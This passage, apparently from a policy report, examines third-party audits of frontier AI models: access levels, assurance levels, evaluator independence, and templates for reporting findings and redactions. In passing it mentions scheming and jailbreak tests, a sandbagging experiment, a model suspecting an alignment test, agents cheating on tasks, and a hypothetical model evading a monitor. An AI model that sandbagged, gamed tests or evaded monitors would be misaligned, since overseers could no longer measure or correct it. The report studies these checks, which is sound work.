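Each company's methods also reflected its experience with its own models. Anthropic used one Claude model to conduct the test conversations and another to score them. The judge usually did not know which model it was scoring, but it could still prefer a familiar style. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores are not meaningful because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. In one of its tests, OpenAI replayed attacks on Claude that people had found to work on particular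 models. Such a test can miss weaknesses that only Claude has.

Automated grading also introduced errors here. In one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for these errors.

Both companies avoided precise comparisons for these reasons, but they agreed on some broad points. Anthropic found o3 at least as well aligned overall as its own models, and OpenAI found that o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best on its scheming tests. Agreement between competitors using different methods is useful evidence, even though one company's numbers can't be converted into the other's.

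### What a common protocol can and cannot fix

A protocol can remove differences that come from choices evaluators make before testing. It can specify the checkpoint, the harness, the token budget, whether the model reasons, the number of attempts and how to count cheating. It can also require evaluators to check for broken tasks. Where no choice is clearly correct, it can have evaluators report several results, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

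Chance variation will remain, and more attempts reduce it only up to a point. On 57% of the tasks in one benchmark from the network's hacking tests, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt is weak evidence of whether it can solve a particular task. But going from five attempts to ten barely reduced the uncertainty in the overall success rate. More attempts also cannot make up for having too few tasks. UK AISI's longer time horizons rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and a different six might give a different result however often the institute repeated them.

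Evaluators should therefore report an interval for both kinds of uncertainty, the number of tasks and attempts, and how often their graders disagreed. A better grading guide can resolve some of those disagreements, but reasonable people will still differ over whether an agent should have sent the data to the doctor. Undetected cheating is harder to quantify, but an evaluator can at least plant known examples and report how many its reviewers catch.

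These problems will grow as audits become broader. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation at each step. Protocols will also have to change, and new results won't be comparable with older ones unless evaluators repeat the earlier tests. OpenAI notes that METR repeated earlier tests when it expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software.

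A common protocol can also lead every evaluator to the same error. If three institutes had tested GPT-6 Astra only with ARC Prize's Standard harness, they would probably have agreed on a score near 63% without learning that the model could solve almost all of the benchmark when it kept its earlier reasoning.

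## Proposed scales for access and assurance

An agreed harness and checkpoint can make two scores comparable, but readers also need to know how much the evaluator could examine and how far to trust its conclusions. Two proposals from January 2026 would each grade one of these. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, grade the access a developer provides, while Brundage and colleagues grade the confidence an audit's findings deserve. The same audit can get different grades on the two scales, since an evaluator may have excellent access and use it badly. The AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions and has no grades.

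### Three parts of access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, calls for the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not specify what that means in practice. To fill this gap, Charnock and colleagues built a taxonomy of access for tests of dangerous capabilities, drawing on published evaluation reports, earlier standards and research. The taxonomy's three parts are model access, model information and time.

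Model access ranges from none before release, through black-box and grey-box, to white-box. Black-box access is broad on this scale and includes the chain of thought, checkpoints, a version of the model without training to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch off filters. Grey-box access adds word probabilities, a limited view of the network's internal activity, and retraining on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, an evaluator can also alter the internal activity and choose the mathematical objective for retraining. Some authors instead count the chain of thought as grey-box, so two evaluators who both report "grey-box access" may have had quite different levels of access.

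Model information covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own evaluations, and its safeguards. Disclosure on each subject can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal evaluations, minimal disclosure means statements about the results, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings on GPT-5. Substantial disclosure adds the methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. Comprehensive disclosure includes the full reports and transcripts, which would let METR check such an assurance.

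Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer window adds delay, and it can also affect which version is tested. If testing starts 20 business days before release, the developer may still be changing the model, so the evaluator may test a version that differs from the released one.

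The three parts also affect one another. Deeper access can partly make up for a short window, because an evaluator with word probabilities can read off how likely an answer is instead of asking the same question many times. But they warn against treating the parts as substitutes in general. In lie-detection experiments by Goyal and colleagues, extra transcripts made up for a missing hidden layer on one model but not on another, which supports that caution.

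### The three Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three cumulative levels.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 adds | Access Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, checkpoints, safeguards-off version, chain of thought, filters that can be switched off | Retraining on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, the filters' responses | All internal activity, retraining with any objective, direct access to the filters |
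| Training data | Excluded topics, topics with harmful uses, areas covered by safety training | Nothing | Detailed breakdown of the data and how the developer selected it |
| Set-up | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and permissions | Non-public tool settings, sampling settings | Design of the agent harness |
| Internal evaluations | Statements about results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
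| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design and measured performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |
| Matching term in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

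The last row comes from the Code's explanation of "appropriate". Best practice means methods that developers generally accept, the state of the art is the forefront of research and practice, and more innovative processes go further.

Charnock and colleagues defined Access Level 1 partly by analogy. The Code requires signatories to share the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards with outside evaluators who monitor a model after release. Sharing these before release should be about as burdensome and risky, so they infer that the Code probably calls for this too. The Code also calls for evaluators to judge whether safeguards work, which they can't do from a bare list of safeguards. Access Level 1 therefore includes the design and performance of filters, although the taxonomy classes these as "substantial" information and the level's official description is "minimal information".

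The time requirement fits the label "best practice" poorly. Charnock and colleagues took the 20 days from the Code, which gives that as an appropriate length for most tests. Developers give evaluators much less time, as the earlier table of testing times shows. An evaluator with white-box access for a week would therefore fall below Access Level 1, as would one with a chat window for an afternoon. This level works as a target for developers, but it cannot describe most of the audits they have arranged so far.

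The case that Access Level 2 is the state of the art is also weaker than it looks. Some of the evidence is OpenAI's 2023 documentation on retraining and word probabilities, which shows that a developer can offer these functions, but not that outside evaluators get them for an unreleased frontier model. The evidence on safeguards is better, because OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their safeguards and details of their design and known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues consider Access Level 2 "clearly within reach" for developers and think existing safeguards, such as controlled interfaces, can handle the remaining security risks.

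Charnock and colleagues placed white-box access in Access Level 3 because, as far as they knew in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. In November, OpenAI promised Goodfire "deep access" to model internals. If such arrangements become common, white-box access will be the state of the art and the match with the Code will have to change. Charnock and colleagues expect such revisions. They also acknowledge that they relied on public information, that people can reasonably read the Code differently, and that even state-of-the-art access may not be enough to comply with it.

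### The four Assurance Levels

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research and work on readiness for advanced AI at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside auditing of frontier developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote with 47 co-authors, as AVERI's founding framework. The co-authors include three people from METR and two from Apollo Research, so evaluators helped write the scale that would be used to grade their own work.

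The paper's AI Assurance Levels depend on how much the evaluator has to take on trust and how much of the company it examines.

| Assurance Level | Basis for the findings | What they cover | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly one system | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
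| 3 | Still fewer assumptions | The relevant systems, processes and risks across the company | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The same | Not yet feasible |

Assurance Level 1 is demanding for a baseline. If it is the best that evaluators had achieved by January 2026, most of their work fell below it, and METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report was among the few exceptions.

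They also compare the practice they observed with the practice they want. The next table gives some of the main differences.

| | Observed practice | Intended practice |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Mostly public information and public products | Internals, training processes, use of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the question and the level |
| Contracts | Separate terms for each audit, rarely public | Standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable evaluator |
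| Control | Developers can influence timing, scope and publication | Evaluators choose methods and criteria, and companies can correct factual errors |
| Object | Individual models and systems | Software, hardware and governance across the company |
| Risks | A few areas, such as hacking and biology | Misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction |
| Lifespan | Reports that can be out of date within days or weeks | Findings that lapse when their stated assumptions no longer hold |

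The last row extends an audit's duration beyond a single visit to include ongoing review. Brundage and colleagues want thorough periodic assessments of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after a new release or serious incident and automated monitoring in between. Lengthening one visit from two weeks to four would not achieve this. A finding about how a company monitors its internal agents might hold only until the company changes its monitors, so the evaluator would have to know when that happened.

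Brundage and colleagues consider Assurance Levels 3 and 4 infeasible for technical and organisational reasons. The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the technical difficulty. METR's team discovered how incomplete its transcripts were by comparing them with the agents' message board, but OpenAI had supplied both. Such a comparison can expose careless or partial disclosure, but a company determined to deceive could edit both sets of records to match, or leave out a second message board. To rule that out, an evaluator would need a way to establish what the company's computers had done without relying on records the company could alter.

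Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise material too sensitive for evaluators to see, and pass on only the results. Evaluators would then depend on results they couldn't check against the original material. In the Hugging Face investigation, people caught some of the AI assistants' errors only because they could look at the original transcripts.

On the organisational side, a company would have to open its governance and computing records as well as its models. Experienced evaluators are also already scarce. Brundage and colleagues want donors, governments and developers to pay for research that makes the two highest levels possible and affordable. Under their proposal, the leading companies would pilot Assurance Level 3 first and Assurance Level 4 later.

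Some tools for deeper access are already in trials. MINT Research describes an access pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. This stops Google from training later models on those prompts.

### AEF-1 and its minimum conditions

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the founding members as Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio, AVERI, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs and a Princeton University project called the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It also reports that the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

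The standard runs to about 19 pages, including a checklist for evaluators to complete. Its conditions include:

- the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator;
- the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares in the developer or its competitors;
- the checklist asks whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor;
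- the evaluator must have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, system prompts, information about training data and processes, internal results, and known vulnerabilities. AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators be able to retrain a model if its users can.

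The access condition sensibly depends on the question, so an evaluator doesn't need a model's weights to test its public safeguards. But someone has to decide what access is sufficient, and an evaluator could always meet the condition by accepting narrow access and then asking a question narrow enough to suit it. AEF-1's statement that an evaluation often needs 20 business days or more is similarly flexible, and SecureBio, a founding member, tested OpenAI's Astra in four business days.

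The Forum cites early adoption by Transluce, SecureBio and METR, which completed the checklist for its *Frontier Risk Report*. SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping a private set of test tasks. Its published principles also bar developers from redacting its results to hide a model's performance or unfavourable findings. Under Anthropic's embedded programme, though, SecureBio needs the company's permission to publish. A developer that cannot redact an unfavourable result might still withhold permission for the whole report.

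AEF-1 does not seem to have changed since its first version. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), from November, still cites Version 1, updated on 4 December 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks for much more than AEF-1. It calls for evaluators to have the access of a highly privileged employee and to communicate directly with the company's board. Companies could make redactions only within a set time and to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. The letter also calls for companies to embed several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree.

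### Gaps in the independence rules

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) contains the most detailed criticism of AEF-1. He objects that the employment question covers only people who work for the developer while serving as evaluators. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer "no". By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

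His examples include METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about automated research. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "no". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks. AEF-1's general rule on potential conflicts would also cover them. A specific question about job talks would still help, because evaluators would not have to decide whether to mention them.

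Bak-Coleman also points out that the ban on control applies to the developer being audited, not to its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an embedded evaluator at OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but even if it did, the ban alone would not prevent Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI.

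These gaps are easy to close. To address the first, Brundage and colleagues had already proposed a waiting period for people who move between developers and evaluators, in either direction. Brundage and Stosz helped write both documents, so the Forum's members knew of the idea. The minimum conditions may omit it because a strict waiting period would shrink a small pool of experts.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues more broadly in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's twelve members are too close to the AI industry and its donors, and he calls the resulting evaluations "captured". His examples show that AEF-1 allows serious conflicts of interest, but not that a conflict changed any finding.

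### Grading three audits

The two scales are easier to judge when applied to real audits, as in the table below. "Missing" means that neither the evaluator nor the developer has published the fact.

| Audit | Access Level | Missing | Assurance Level | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 at most | Length of testing; information about training data and safeguards; control over filters | Probably 1 | How far METR checked OpenAI's answers |
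| Hugging Face investigation | Below 1 | Nothing that would change the grade | Between 1 and 2 | What the remaining transcripts contained |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Anywhere from below 1 to 3 | Whether Apollo can retrain models, switch off their safeguards or read their internals | Possibly 2 | How much of OpenAI's models and training Apollo can examine |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol meets several requirements of Access Level 1, since METR had access to the chain of thought, a version that apparently lacked safeguards, and some of OpenAI's internal results. METR did not publish how long it tested the model, so it is unclear whether it had the required 20 business days. If it had about two weeks, as with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the audit would fall below Access Level 1 despite METR's unusually broad access. The audit fits Assurance Level 1 better, because METR examined one system and based its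 conclusions partly on test scores from OpenAI.

The Hugging Face investigators fall below Access Level 1 because they could not query the main model. Yet they eventually had about 1,300 transcripts from one of OpenAI's own evaluations, a kind of material that Charnock and colleagues reserve for Access Level 3. The comparison is a little unfair because the levels were designed for capability tests, not incident investigations. On the assurance scale, the investigators did much of what Level 2 requires by using non-public evidence and checking whether OpenAI's selection was complete. They did not assess risks across the company, and OpenAI had excluded its safeguards from the scope.

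Apollo has four months at OpenAI, far longer than Access Level 3 requires, and access to some training data and code. The published terms mention checkpoints but not whether Apollo can retrain them, see word probabilities or read internal activity. These details alone could move the access grade by two levels. The Assurance Level depends mainly on scope. If Apollo can examine only "one part of one model's training", as its head of research complained, it will struggle to assess risks across the company, however deep its access to that part.

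An outsider who grades audits from public documents will repeatedly find gaps like these. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to analyse twelve evaluation projects, but contract terms were secret, so the researchers had to judge access and independence from what they could see. They treated "not documented" as unreported rather than absent. They also found that AEF-1 fitted some projects imperfectly, because it was written for outside evaluations of developers' systems.

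### What a single grade leaves out

The Hugging Face case shows that a single number can describe uneven access badly. Charnock and colleagues anticipated some of this. They write that companies need not provide the same level in every respect, and recommend using the taxonomy as a menu. But an audit reaches an Access Level only if it meets every requirement of that level and the ones below, so a single gap can lower the rating however much other access the auditors had. A short profile, such as "No access to the main model, comprehensive transcripts, six days on site", would give readers far more information than "below Access Level 1" without being much longer.

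Both scales also give higher grades for deeper access even when the evaluator may not need it to answer the audit's question. An evaluator testing whether a chatbot's public filters stop requests for pathogens would gain little from gradients, which show how each weight affects the model's output. Charnock and colleagues leave it to future research to determine which questions need deeper access. Brundage and colleagues partly address the problem by saying access should be proportional to both the audit's scope and the level of assurance. Evaluators then need not collect material they have no use for, but readers may still assume that a higher level always means a better audit.

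The evidence for the order of the Access Levels is also mixed. Charnock and colleagues cite the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues as part of their evidence that white-box access is best for finding hidden abilities. In that experiment, retraining on correct answers, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box, helped the investigators more than white-box probes did. The experiment therefore supports moving from Access Level 1 to 2 more strongly than moving from 2 to 3.

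A developer could also use a high grade from a narrow audit as advertising. For example, it might give an evaluator everything in Access Level 3 for 25 business days, but ask only whether the model can help make chemical weapons. The developer could then truthfully announce the highest level of outside access even though nobody had tested the model's hacking skills. This would be a misuse of the scale, because Charnock and colleagues present their levels as descriptions of access, but a customer could not tell from the label that the audit was narrow.

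The Assurance Levels are harder to misuse in this way, since Assurance Level 2 already requires auditors to examine risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues also want every report to state its scope alongside its level, and they propose a body that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. Their scale has a different weakness: people may take its name to mean that it measures safety. An audit at Assurance Level 2 could conclude, with good evidence, that a company's safeguards are poor. If the company announced only the level, customers would learn how reliable the audit's conclusion was but not what it was.

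## Proposed templates for reporting audit findings

To compare the findings of two audits, readers need details such as the model version, the scoring rule and the developer's power over the report's text. A grade for access or assurance does not include these details or the findings themselves. Researchers have measured how often published reports omit such details, and several groups have proposed templates for including them.

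### What existing reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) coded 20 reports on frontier models published between 2023 and early 2025. Seven came from METR, Apollo Research or government institutes, and the rest from developers. Each report received 2 points for comprehensive information on a topic, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. The scores measure only reporting, so a report would get full marks for review if it stated that nobody had reviewed the work and justified this.

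All 20 reports described, at least minimally, what the evaluators tested and how. Only 12 gave any information about the evaluators' expertise, and seven about their access and resources. Three covered what Staufer and colleagues call integrity, meaning how the evaluators were chosen and paid, their conflicts of interest and their contracts. All three came from developers and mostly described the people hired to provide human comparison scores. None of the reports stated what changes would make its findings out of date.

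All seven outside reports scored zero on integrity, although independence is the main reason to bring in an outsider. Reporting has since improved somewhat, at least at METR, whose reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol open with notes on independence.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined fewer reports in more detail. They used STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped write, to assess OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them graded the reporting separately. All three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

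STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, which left 23 to grade. Of these, 16 were each at least partly met by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven. OpenAI's account of the biology test ProtocolQA at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. Anthropic's best account met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met five of 19. None of the reports included an example question, fully described elicitation, or said what result would have shown its conclusion to be wrong. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time, so typical reports were probably worse.

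A single detail in a report can help readers make sense of differing results. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test by SecureBio, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI could not have flagged its format as a departure from SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published that method only after the o3 report. But OpenAI had stated its format, so readers could later work out why the two comparisons differed.

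*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used software to check about 102,000 published results for missing information. For 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations, the record lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

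Reuel and colleagues drew on shared databases, which may omit some settings that the original reports include. The 96.5% figure is therefore a better measure of what readers can easily compare than of what evaluators have disclosed.

### The main templates

Of the proposed templates, Staufer and colleagues' audit cards cover the circumstances of an audit most fully. The researchers drew the fields from 25 papers and refined them in interviews with ten experts. Evaluators describe who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how independent they were, and who reviewed the work. For each topic, they also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The checklist includes questions that few reports answer, such as whether the developer restricted any access and whether the evaluators had enough time. For technical details of particular methods,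 Staufer and colleagues refer evaluators to other guides.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is much more precise about the test itself. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it for developers' model reports after consulting 23 experts. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and one point for meeting the fuller version. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. Readers should find everything in one document, so a human comparison score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper does not count.

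For full credit under STREAM, developers must also state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they set these thresholds before or after running the test. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills, while a higher score calls for more testing. STREAM recommends setting thresholds beforehand, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. OpenAI did not share its thresholds with METR during the gpt-oss review.

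Version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues planned to update it and thought it would be relatively easy to extend to tests of hacking or AI self-improvement. In May 2026, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* still described STREAM as excluding randomised trials, which can measure how much an AI model helps people with a task.

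In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators report the claim they are testing, the content of the tests, the system, the budget, the elicitation methods and their checks on validity. The budget includes tokens, attempts and, where possible, the expected cost of each success. These figures are useful because an attack that works once in 50 attempts may still be dangerous if attempts are cheap.

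The validity checks cover cheating, refusals, broken tasks, test questions that leaked into training data, and deliberate underperformance. For example, OpenAI describes Apollo Research's test of whether GPT-5.5 would underperform when high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. Reporting only the scores would have made the result look more reassuring than it was.

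OpenAI's list has no field for conflicts of interest or for the developer's control over the text. It also does not specify how evaluators should assess claims about misalignment, the subject of much of the embedded work at OpenAI.

The closest government equivalent is *What information should AI evaluators share?* by ISED, Canada's department for innovation and industry. The paper is part of a series by members of the international network of government institutes. ISED says evaluators should report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any potential conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations.

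ISED's post offers guidance rather than its own template, but it links to a report template from the US institute. NIST has also published two drafts. MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026) describes the first, a set of templates for documenting datasets and models. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the second, a four-stage method for designing evaluations, which was open for comment until 6 October.

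| Field | Audit cards | STREAM | OpenAI's guidance | ISED's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Goals, threats and parts of the system | Ability, threat and the meaning of scores | Claim and content of the tests | Purpose and context of use |
| Exclusions | Parts deliberately left out | Major limits on relevance to the threat | How closely the test matches the claim | Where results may not generalise |
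| Version | Version and components | Version, active safeguards, difference from the released model | Model, reasoning setting, safeguards | Version and settings |
| Evaluator's access | Black-, grey- or white-box, documents, restrictions | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Elapsed time | Time allowed and whether it was enough | Time to interpret results before release | Running time of the tests only | Not listed |
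| Harness | Tools and scaffolding | Prompts, tools, scaffolding, resource limits | Harness, tools and budget | Prompts and settings |
| Scoring rules | How to interpret scores | Format, rubric, graders and their agreement | How cheating and other problems affected scores | Metric, and the judge model's prompt or human rubric |
| Uncertainty | Limitations in general | Interval and number of runs | Number of attempts; whether the score is a lower bound | Confidence intervals and systematic errors |
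| Conflicts of interest | Financial ties, selection, payment, contracts | Developer's role in making the test; graders' affiliations | Not listed | Relationship with the developer |
| Redactions | Non-disclosure terms | Outside confirmation of withheld details | Allows omissions for security or confidentiality | What to withhold from which audience |

### A minimum common record

All four templates cover scope, version, harness, scoring and some form of uncertainty or limitation. A record with only those fields would explain a test score fairly well, but it would omit access, time, conflicts of interest and control over the text, which differ most between the audits described in earlier sections. A useful minimum therefore adds these four to the common fields. An expiry condition is also worth including, since it takes only one sentence to write and readers would know when to stop relying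 on the result.

The ten-field record below synthesizes the templates and is not a published standard. It describes METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and the American and British institutes' joint report on OpenAI's o1. Some entries for o1 come from Staufer and colleagues' grades of how fully the institutes reported a topic.

| Field | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | US and UK institutes on o1, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
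| 1. Question | Could the model fully automate AI research or reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement? | How capable is it in hacking, biology, and software and AI development? |
| 2. Exclusions | Testing focused on capability, not alignment | No judgement on whether the model was safe to release |
| 3. System tested | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | One pre-release version without the full public safeguards |
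| 4. Access | Chain of thought, questionnaire answers, some incidents and test scores from OpenAI | Chain of thought not stated; access graded 1 out of 2 |
| 5. Time | Not stated | "Limited period" |
| 6. Harness and budget | METR's ReAct harness; budget not stated | Prompts adjusted and tool problems repaired after practice runs |
| 7. Scoring and uncertainty | 11.3 hours (5 to 40), 71 hours (13 to 11,400) or over 270 hours, depending on how cheating counts | Methods graded 1 out of 2, limitations 2 out of 2 |
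| 8. Conflicts of interest | Non-disclosure agreement; payment not stated | Integrity graded 0 out of 2 |
| 9. Control over the text | OpenAI had to approve it; conclusions and tone unchanged; removed facts not stated | OpenAI saw initial findings; right to change or approve the text not stated |
| 10. Expiry | Not stated | Not stated |

Readers can compare the kind of evidence in the two records by placing them side by side. Each evaluator tested an OpenAI model before release, using a version that apparently had fewer safeguards than the public one, so safeguards are less likely to explain either evaluator's low scores. Both evaluators also warned against treating their results as final.

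Readers cannot use the record to compare the two models' abilities, because the evaluators used different tasks and harnesses, and no reporting format can convert a time horizon into a score on a biology test. A later METR post would be much easier to compare with METR's earlier one, especially if METR again published its estimates under all three ways of counting cheating.

The evaluators' independence can't be compared either, because METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its text, while the institutes did not state whether they had worked under a similar condition. "Not stated" should count as a gap. Otherwise, evaluators who disclose awkward terms will look worse than those who omit them.

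METR does not say in its post whether it was paid, but it says elsewhere that it takes no payment for evaluations. STREAM's rule that everything belongs in one document is meant for cases like this, where someone who reads only the post would miss that information.

### Removing a fact and changing a conclusion

Suppose an evaluator writes that a model evaded a company's monitor in 12 of 200 runs and that the monitor is therefore inadequate. The developer could ask for three different changes:

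- If the evaluator removes the monitor's internal name, readers lose nothing they need.
- If it removes "12 of 200", the conclusion stays the same, but readers can't tell whether the monitor failed in 6% of runs or 60%.
- If it replaces "inadequate" with "could be improved", every fact remains but the conclusion is weaker.

A report needs to state what the evaluator removed and, separately, whether the developer's comments changed any conclusion, because a list of removed passages would not reveal a changed conclusion. METR's GPT-5.6 Sol post covers changes to conclusions but not removals, so METR could have removed harmless details without readers knowing.

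A statement that the information removed from a report did not matter, like the one in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, covers only the evaluator's own conclusions. For example, the date a developer first used a model internally may be irrelevant to an evaluator measuring the model's capabilities, but readers need it to check whether the safety tests came first.

An evaluator can make such statements more useful by linking each removal to the conclusion that the removed material supports. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate part of this with an invented exam question about modifying a pathogen. They tell readers that four protocol steps, about 600 words in all, have been removed from the answer. An evaluator could likewise mark a gap as "number of failed runs, removed at the developer's request as a trade secret, supports conclusion 2". If even that would reveal too much, the evaluator could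 publish only the number of removals of each kind.

The evaluator needs permission to disclose redactions before the work begins. Apollo has this permission for its pilot at OpenAI. METR and Redwood lacked it for their summary of OpenAI's monitoring exercise, so they could not have filled in a template's redaction field.

### Confidential annexes and disputed removals

Some evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish but could go into a confidential annex for a regulator or government institute. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party provides a statement for the public report. ISED similarly distinguishes what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. A working method for evading safeguards might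 go to the developer and a government institute, while the public learns only that it exists and how serious it is.

An annex is much more valuable to readers if the recipient confirms that the evidence in it supports the findings, for example by writing "We read the 12 transcripts, and they support the finding that the monitor is inadequate." Confirming only that the transcripts arrived is nearly worthless. The recipient needs enough time and expertise to check the evidence, and it has to protect another copy of the sensitive material. A government institute that tests models by voluntary agreement may also be reluctant to embarrass a developer whose next model it hopes to test.

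Even with an annex, the evaluator and developer may disagree over what belongs in it. If the evaluator believes the public should know the failure rate and the developer calls it a trade secret, the party with the contractual right to redact decides whether it is published. A neutral reviewer could decide instead, but none of the four templates sets out such a procedure. The nearest precedent is a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, which Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented at a workshop in October 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the proposal included an adjudication process for flaws, but not for redactions.

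A reviewer of disputed removals would need to read the full text, apply grounds that both sides had agreed in advance, and decide by a deadline. Without a deadline, the developer could delay the decision until the finding was out of date. The reviewer could also order a compromise, such as publishing "fewer than one run in ten" instead of the exact number.

Suitable reviewers would be hard to find because they would need technical knowledge, secure access and no ties to either side, and most experts in the field have worked with the companies. For small disputes, it would be simpler to let evaluators state in the report that they had objected to a removal. Readers would still not learn the failure rate, but they would know that the evaluator thought the report should include it.

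### Box-ticking, burden and dangerous detail

Critics of templates worry that evaluators will fill in every field without telling readers much. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this in STREAM by asking specific questions, such as whether someone independent had reviewed the answer key. Five people also used a late draft of STREAM to score two reports, which helped the team find unclear wording. But a report can satisfy STREAM completely even if the evaluation is poor, because STREAM measures only whether readers have enough information to notice the problems. ISED warns that overly rigid standards may also encourage gaming.

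Some fields in audit cards and STREAM give full marks for stating that a check was not done and explaining why. This rewards honesty, but it also means that a developer could earn a high total by justifying the checks it skipped. Publishing the completed fields without a total score would avoid most of this problem. Readers would then see, for example, that nobody had checked the automated grader against human experts, rather than just a score of 24 out of 28.

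The burden on small evaluators is a more serious objection. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time from organisations already short of it, and one of their interviewees said that resources such as time are hard to measure in a chaotic situation. Reuel and colleagues point out that evaluators have not widely adopted manual checklists, partly because the forms duplicate work. Reuel's team fills in its own cards automatically from existing databases and accepts incomplete ones.

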